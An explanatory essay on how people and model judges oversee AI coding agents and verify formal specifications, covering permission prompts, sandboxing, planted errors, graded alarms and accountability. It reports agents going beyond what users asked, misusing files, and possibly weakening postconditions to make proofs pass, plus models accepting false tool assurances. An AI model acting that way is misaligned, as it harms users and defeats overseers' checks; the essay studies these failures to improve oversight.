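Coding agents already interrupt developers often, mostly to ask permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems on the market ask for approval while they work, and that a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests. The usual alternative is to let another model decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed five commercial agents and concluded that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review they can't inspect or control.

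According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and within weeks they showed approval fatigue, paying less attention to each request as the requests piled up. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of a coding agent's requests are presumably harmless.

Anthropic's remedy, described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), was a sandbox, a set of boundaries that the operating system enforces. The two main boundaries let the agent change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. Within them, the agent works without asking for permission. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84%.

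That figure counts prompts and doesn't measure the quality of the remaining decisions. Those decisions could improve, because the remaining requests are more likely to deserve refusal. Suppose a developer used to see 100 prompts and refuse 7. If the sandbox removed 84 prompts that the developer would have approved, 7 of the remaining 16, or 44%, would deserve refusal. The true share is probably lower, because the sandbox also removes the need to refuse some bad requests. Still, people are better at finding faults when faults are more common, so there is reason to expect some improvement.

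*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives reason for doubt. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action by hand, and another left the review to a model. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

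The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who had to approve each action individually. The rule writers set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put most decisions off until later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. The rules also did not clearly save time once the time spent writing them was included.

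Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful with the prompts that remained. The three set-ups differed in several ways, so the drop in prompts may not have caused the worse decisions. Perhaps people who had written a rule felt that they had already dealt with the risk. The participants were not developers, although some vibe coders have no more software training than they had.

Prompts can also fail because they leave out what the user needs to know. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of them with confirmed harm. Review by the user played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so at least six involved both. A typical uninformative prompt shows a command such as `python3 setup.py` but not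 which files the script will change. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, these counts can't show how risky automatic approval is.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user reviews them. It asks for permission during the work only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a password file. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task, so the user had to catch it in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

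Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what a developer wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more about their permission decisions. How closely practitioners look depends on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't turn it into a standing permission. They also recommend letting users indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

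Research on permission prompts is direct evidence of how people respond to an agent's frequent questions, but only an analogy for how well they judge specifications. A request to delete a folder concerns one event, and a developer who knows what is in the folder can usually answer it, though the deletion may do immediate and permanent harm. A sandbox can keep a bad command away from important files, but it can't correct a wrong specification. A specification covers every permitted input. Approving it does no immediate damage, and the developer can withdraw the approval later, but only after discovering the fault.

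The analogy does suggest a way to ask fewer questions about proofs. An agent could add loop invariants and assertions without permission, because the verifier checks them. It would have to ask before changing a precondition or postcondition or adding an assumption. The prompt would describe the effect of the change instead of the formula. If the agent wanted to drop the condition that the result must be in the list, the developer would read, "The function may now return 20 for [5, 2, 10]." A developer could also forbid the agent to weaken a postcondition to get a proof through. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Yan's results suggest that many people would choose "ask" and then approve the change.

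### Training people on the aid's failures

Telling people that an aid can be wrong has little effect. The medical students in the prescribing experiment were told to double-check every alert, but most still followed the false ones. Letting people experience an error may work better.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether people check an automated aid more after experiencing its errors in training. The 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Some met wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that the aid could make mistakes. Those who had met wrong diagnoses later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, although they still didn't check all of it. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had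 checked least.

The experiment is small, but there is related evidence from programmers. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the gain, and their vigilance may have faded quickly.

A training session for a verifier could use the four verdicts on the largest-number function. The developer would approve the half-specification, see the code pass, and then watch it return 0 for [−7, −2, −5]. Next, they would see correct code fail the over-strict specification, ask the agent to repair it, and watch the agent break it. The session should include both cases, because someone who has only seen false alarms might learn to dismiss failures.

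### Planting errors in everyday work

Unlike one-time training, planted errors can continue for as long as people do the job. Airports have used them for years through threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A message then appears, either explaining that the threat the screener reported was fictional or revealing that the screener missed it. This gives screeners regular feedback and makes threats appear more often. It is hard to establish whether it leads them to find more real weapons, because nobody can count the weapons that get through unnoticed.

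Laboratory work on visual search supports the idea. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, although their ability to tell targets from non-targets stays the same. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people from demanding too much evidence when targets became rare again.

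Planted errors should therefore help a developer like Ben, who can tell sound specifications from faulty ones but leans towards accepting. If they moved Ben to a neutral criterion, Ben would perform much like Ana, letting fewer faulty specifications through but rejecting many more sound ones. Planted errors would help Cleo far less, because Cleo has trouble telling the two apart. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment had even lower sensitivity than Cleo, so planted errors alone would mostly make them reject more of everything.

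One study planted errors in a programming tool to measure attention, not to improve it. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year programming course an AI tool that suggested one line of code at a time. Now and then the tool suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as `count--`, which subtracts one, where the student needed `count++`, which adds one. The students didn't know about these attention checks, and accepting a wrong line counted as failing one.

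Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will also accept the planted errors. Comparing how often each student accepted planted lines and ordinary ones would measure attention better. Failing the checks only weakly predicted a lower score on the programming task (a correlation of −0.17). Students could repair a bad line later, and the tests alerted them to errors, but a developer who approves a weak specification gets no such warning.

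For specifications, the planted error would have to resemble the usual fault, a missing condition. A tool could take a sound specification, delete one condition, and show the result for approval. If the developer approved it, the tool would reveal the missing condition and put it back. This would train developers to look for gaps, which planting a visible slip like `count--` does not. But the tool needs a specification known to be sound, and a vibe coder's project has few of those. It could use a library of standard examples instead, though developers might learn to recognise them.

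Planted errors are also a slow way to measure one person. If one specification in 20 contained a planted error, a developer would have to review 400 specifications to encounter 20 errors. Someone who caught 10 of the 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A team could pool its results, but the pooled rate would not show which member had stopped reading.

### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

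The designs discussed so far try to keep the developer alert. A graded alarm instead helps the developer decide how much attention a failure deserves. It shows how likely it is that something is wrong, using levels such as "possible fault" and "probable fault" where an ordinary alarm is only on or off.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. People tracked a moving target while watching a set of numbers for signs of a problem, and a coloured light or a synthetic voice indicated how likely a problem was. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load. But in one of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary versions, which showed the AI's percentage confidence whenever the AI was unsure, participants did no better than with the explanation alone.

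A verifier has good grounds for grading its failures, because some come with much stronger evidence than others. The following scheme is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it on developers:

| Message | What the tool has established | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterexample found | Running the code on this input breaks the specification | Decide whether the output is right |
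| Timed out | The proof did not finish, and a search found no such input | Let the agent look for a missing hint, and keep the failure open |

The tool should run the code on a suspected counterexample before showing it to the developer. A verifier that represents a loop only by its invariant can produce an input that causes no failure when the program runs. Such an input suggests that the invariant is too weak, so the tool shouldn't show it under the first message.

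The earlier hypothetical example, with 100 real faults and 180 false alarms, shows what grading could achieve. Suppose a search finds a counterexample for 80 of the faulty programs:

| | Real faults | False alarms | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All failures together | 100 | 180 | 36% |
| Counterexample found | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Timed out | 20 | 180 | 10% |

A developer could now take every failure in the first group seriously without changing any correct code. The 100% holds only because every specification in the example is correct. An over-strict specification also produces counterexamples, so the message has to present the input as a case where the code and specification disagree, and leave open which is wrong.

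The second group is a risk because it contains a fifth of the real faults, and developers who learn that nine in ten of these failures are spurious may start dismissing them all. Grading would then reduce needless repairs but lead developers to ignore more bugs. To limit this, the tool could keep searching for a counterexample in the background and move the failure to the first group if it found one. It should also avoid printing a percentage until it has measured one on similar projects, since people tend to judge an aid by what they hear about its reliability.

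### Which design suits which mistake

The ranking below goes by the strength of the evidence that a design improves people's checking or judgement, whatever the task:

| Rank | Design | Mistake it addresses | Best evidence | Evidence from programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Forced reflection | Following wrong advice | Experiment with 199 people | None on specifications; similar tasks show no clear gain |
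| 2 | Training on failures | Checking too little | Experiment with 24 people | Better defect-finding after feedback, with no control group |
| 3 | Graded alarms | Needless repairs after false alarms | Laboratory tests with simple displays | None |
| 4 | Planted errors | Missing faults that are rare | Laboratory tests of visual search | 55 students, as a measurement only |
| 5 | Fewer prompts | Approving out of fatigue | Company data on the number of prompts | No evidence of better decisions |

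Forced reflection and training on failures would swap places if the ranking gave more weight to how closely an experiment resembles programming than to its size. Training also takes less time overall, because it happens once, while forced reflection adds time to every approval. Fewer prompts ranks last because the only experiment that measured the quality of the remaining decisions found that they were worse. Sandboxing is still worth having because it limits the damage when somebody approves the wrong command.

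When a weak specification misses behaviour elsewhere in the program, the five designs can at most make a developer look harder or more often. The developer still has to think of the missing behaviour. Graded alarms can't help at all here, because the proof succeeds and no alarm sounds.

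## Is the developer weaker than the other parts of the process?

Forced reflection, training and planted errors are all meant to improve the developer's performance, which is the best use of effort only if the developer is the weak point. Experiments could test this if the weak point is defined as the part of the process where a given amount of money or time would prevent the most flaws from getting through. By that definition, a developer who checks badly isn't necessarily the weak point, because the same money or time might prevent more flaws if spent on the model that writes the specification, the tools that check it or the interface that presents it.

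### Counting the flaws that get through

Suppose a model writes 100 specifications for repository issues and 44 of them are flawed, the share that failed the audit in *SWE-Proof*. Suppose also that developers accept 51% of the flawed ones and 74% of the sound ones, like the programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested:

| | Flawed ones accepted | Sound ones accepted | Flawed share of those accepted |
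| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 44 | 56 | 44% |
| Review at these rates | 22 | 41 | 35% |
| The model writes half as many flawed ones | 11 | 58 | 16% |
| Developers miss half as many | 11 | 41 | 21% |
| Developers are only stricter | 11 | 27 | 29% |

The number of flaws that get through is the number written multiplied by the share that developers miss. Halving either one halves the result, so the better one to target is whichever is easier to halve, even though 51% is a bigger number than 44%. Writing fewer flaws also means that sound specifications replace flawed ones, so developers accept 58 sound specifications instead of 41.

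In the last row, developers have the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion. They let through only 11 flaws but also reject more than half of the sound specifications.

The example combines two studies with different tasks and mostly different flaws. The programmers in Kaufman's study judged over-strict postconditions, whereas the usual fault in *SWE-Proof* was missing behaviour, and nobody knows how often developers would notice such omissions. If they accepted flawed specifications as readily as sound ones, 33 flawed specifications would get through and make up 44% of those accepted, the same share as with no review.

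If flaws were rarer, with only 2 flawed specifications in 100, as might happen with short textbook functions, review at these rates would catch one flawed specification and reject 25 sound ones. It would then help most if the developer rejected fewer sound specifications.

Some improvements don't depend on the developer's skill. In *SWE-Proof*, the same agent wrote flawed specifications for 54.0% of the issues when it used Nagini, a verifier for Python, and for 38.6% when it used Lean. Switching from Nagini to Lean would therefore remove more than a quarter of the flawed specifications before anyone reviewed them. The switch would not be worthwhile if developers found Lean much harder to read, but nobody has measured whether they do.

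Replacing the formal specification with structured English gives up much of the protection, though it may seem an easy way to help the developer. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification in structured English, 97.8% of the agent's patches passed the tests, but auditors found no differences from the accepted fix in only 80.0%. With formal specifications, the average fell only from 95.1% to 94.2% when the code also had to pass verification.

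### Would another model judge better?

A reviewing model is another possible improvement, and it probably costs less than the two minutes or so of a programmer's time spent on a postcondition. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models notice that a specification doesn't match its description, using 3,234 pairs of descriptions and formal statements, including 362 for Dafny. Its score is the average of the share of sound specifications a judge accepts and the share of flawed ones it rejects, so guessing earns 50%. Kaufman's programmers would score 61% on this measure.

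A model that sees both texts tends to read the specification in the light of the description. If the description asks for a sorted list, the model expects the specification to describe sorting. *claimcheck* therefore splits the work:

1. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the description.
2. Another model compares the translation with the description and reports whether they promise the same thing.

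In one Dafny example, the description asks for a function that removes the first element of a list. The specification keeps the elements from the first position to the second-to-last. The translation, written without knowledge of the description, describes a list missing its last element, which makes the mismatch obvious.

These are the scores on the Dafny pairs. In the two-step version here, the judge also sees the specification itself:

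| Judge | One step | Two steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without extended reasoning | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 88% |

Hiding the specification from the judge raised Claude's score slightly further, to 93%. Letting the translating model see the description raised the share of flaws the judge missed by 6 to 9 percentage points across the four formal languages. An accurate English account of the specification evidently helped the models, although exact comments gave Kaufman's programmers no clear benefit.

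All four models scored above the programmers' 61%, but the tasks differ too much for a ranking. Amster and colleagues used short textbook programs with planted flaws, while the flaws in Kaufman's experiment came from language models. Models do worse on such flaws. A model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that Agarwal and colleagues caught by running them on test cases. Amster and colleagues also cite an experiment with model-written Lean statements in which translating first did worse than comparing the two texts directly.

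A judge may score well without understanding the specification. In *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026), three models checked database specifications for defects and scored between 81% and 89% on 247 new cases. A rule based only on the specification's length scored 88%. Amster and colleagues guarded against one such shortcut, spotting edits, by rewriting many sound specifications without changing their meaning.

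*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes mechanical checks that test a formal statement on numbers and look for statements that are true for trivial reasons. These checks found mistakes that every model judge in its experiments had missed.

No published study appears to have scored people and models on the same specifications against an independent answer. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) comes close, but it treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so it can only measure how closely the models agree with them. In two disputed cases, the models judged a specification unfaithful, but the experts decided after discussion that it was faithful.

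*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) found that human-written specifications met its strict test for 50 problems, and AI-written ones met it for 59 when the best available model was used for each problem. The two sets of problems overlapped only partly. If people and models also miss different flaws when reviewing, using both would catch more flaws than using either alone.

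In the worked example, if a model that misses 26% of flaws reviewed the specifications first, it would pass 11 of the 44 flawed ones on to the developer. If the developer still missed 51% of those, about 6 would get through. If the developer caught nothing that the model had missed, or trusted the model's approval, all 11 would get through, which is still half of the 22 that get past the developer alone. The 26% comes from programming-contest problems, though, and a model reviewing a repository issue would also have to work out which other functions the change affects.

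### Models believe reassurance more readily than alarms

A model that adjudicates also has to interpret a tool's reports. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat such reports when they are false. They used pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair showing the same function before and after a security flaw was repaired. A model read one version, along with notes from a static analysis tool, and decided whether the function was vulnerable or safe.

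Some notes were true and others were fabricated. The fabricated notes on vulnerable functions were false assurances that the missing safety check was there, and those on repaired functions were false alarms that an existing check was missing or didn't work. Anyone who read the function could refute these notes. For example, one assurance cited a line as the check that a number was not negative, but the line only returned −1. Liu and Gao ran 16,572 audits with eleven model set-ups from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot.

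False assurances did more damage than false alarms. DeepSeek's chat model recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they were falsely reassuring. With false alarms, the share of repaired functions that it correctly called safe rose from 67% to 79%. False assurances significantly lowered the detection of real flaws in four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven set-ups.

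The models' answers suggest why. After an alarm, a model usually looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. An assurance gave it no reason to look, so it often just repeated the claim. When Liu and Gao asked the chat model only to check the notes, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore recognise most of the false assurances but often hadn't checked them. It also refuted 45% of the true warnings, so some of its success with false alarms may come from a general tendency to dismiss warnings.

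Telling a model to be careful didn't reliably help. One change of wording raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to develop it, but on new functions accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. It worked better to check the notes in a separate step and then show the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. This raised the model's accuracy from 54% to 66% on 141 new functions. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

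This evidence comes from models that read static analysis, so it applies to verifiers only by analogy. It suggests that a model may rely too much on a pass, as alarm research predicts for people, but might resist some of the false alarms that medical students obeyed. A false alarm caused by a missing loop invariant is a harder case, because no line in the program proves the alarm wrong. A cautious design would ask one model to review the specification without telling it that the proof had succeeded. Nobody appears to have tested this design. Liu and Gao did not include models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

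### What people had to check in the Riemann proof

People can leave an enormous amount of checking to a machine if the part they check themselves is small and well understood. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Several independent programs had checked the proof, so nobody had to read all of it to know that it was valid.

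People still had to know that the machine had proved the right statement. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is ½. Experts had vetted a formal version of this statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

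The assumptions needed checking too. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms would have revealed a line with the effect of Dafny's `assume false`.

Checking a formal statement isn't always easy for mathematicians. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about interpreting such proofs, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines a large release of mathematics papers by OpenAI, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

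Long definitions are harder for people to check. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. The author considered the successful proof the best evidence that the statement was right. That is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. In software, leaving a condition out of the specification makes the proof easier, so a successful proof is much weaker evidence that the specification is complete.

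Ordinary software rarely has an expert-vetted formal statement like Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A sorting function or a published encryption standard may come close, but a shop's rule for cancelled orders is specific to that business. The developer often has to decide what the rule is while approving its formal version, and usually does so alone. Another difference is that the experts vetted the Riemann statement before there was a proof, so no success message could influence them.

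### Who answers for a missed flaw?

The developer also knows what the program is for, which the arithmetic leaves out because it treats the developer as a filter. A reviewing model can compare a specification only with what somebody has written down. In one group of Amster and colleagues' test cases, the specification was right and the description was wrong. A model could report the mismatch, but only somebody who knew the program's purpose could say which one to change. If the developer never mentions refunds, a model might guess that they matter, but the developer still has to confirm it.

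It would be unfair to blame the developer for whatever gets through. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

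An approval button makes it easy to blame the developer, because it records that they accepted the specification but not whether they could have found the flaw. About nine in ten of the programmers in Kaufman's study accepted the incorrect postcondition for `common`, so blaming any one of them would do little to prevent the next mistake. It is fairer to ask whether most competent developers would have caught the flaw with the same information and time. If they wouldn't, the responsibility lies mainly with whoever designed the process and chose to depend on that approval. A developer who approved the specification without opening it, or switched off a check to meet a deadline, has less of an excuse.

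Professional developers seem to want control over work they are accountable for. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI involved. Most accepted AI producing work under their oversight. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf. But developers were more willing to let AI make decisions when a task was mentally demanding, and judging a formal specification is mentally demanding.

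The survey recorded preferences, not behaviour. Only about 15% of the developers who received it responded, and Choudhuri and colleagues excluded 412 people whose written answers had too little content. The sample may therefore overrepresent people with firm views about control. It also consists of professionals at a large software company, whereas vibe coders may have chosen that way of working to avoid supervising the AI closely.
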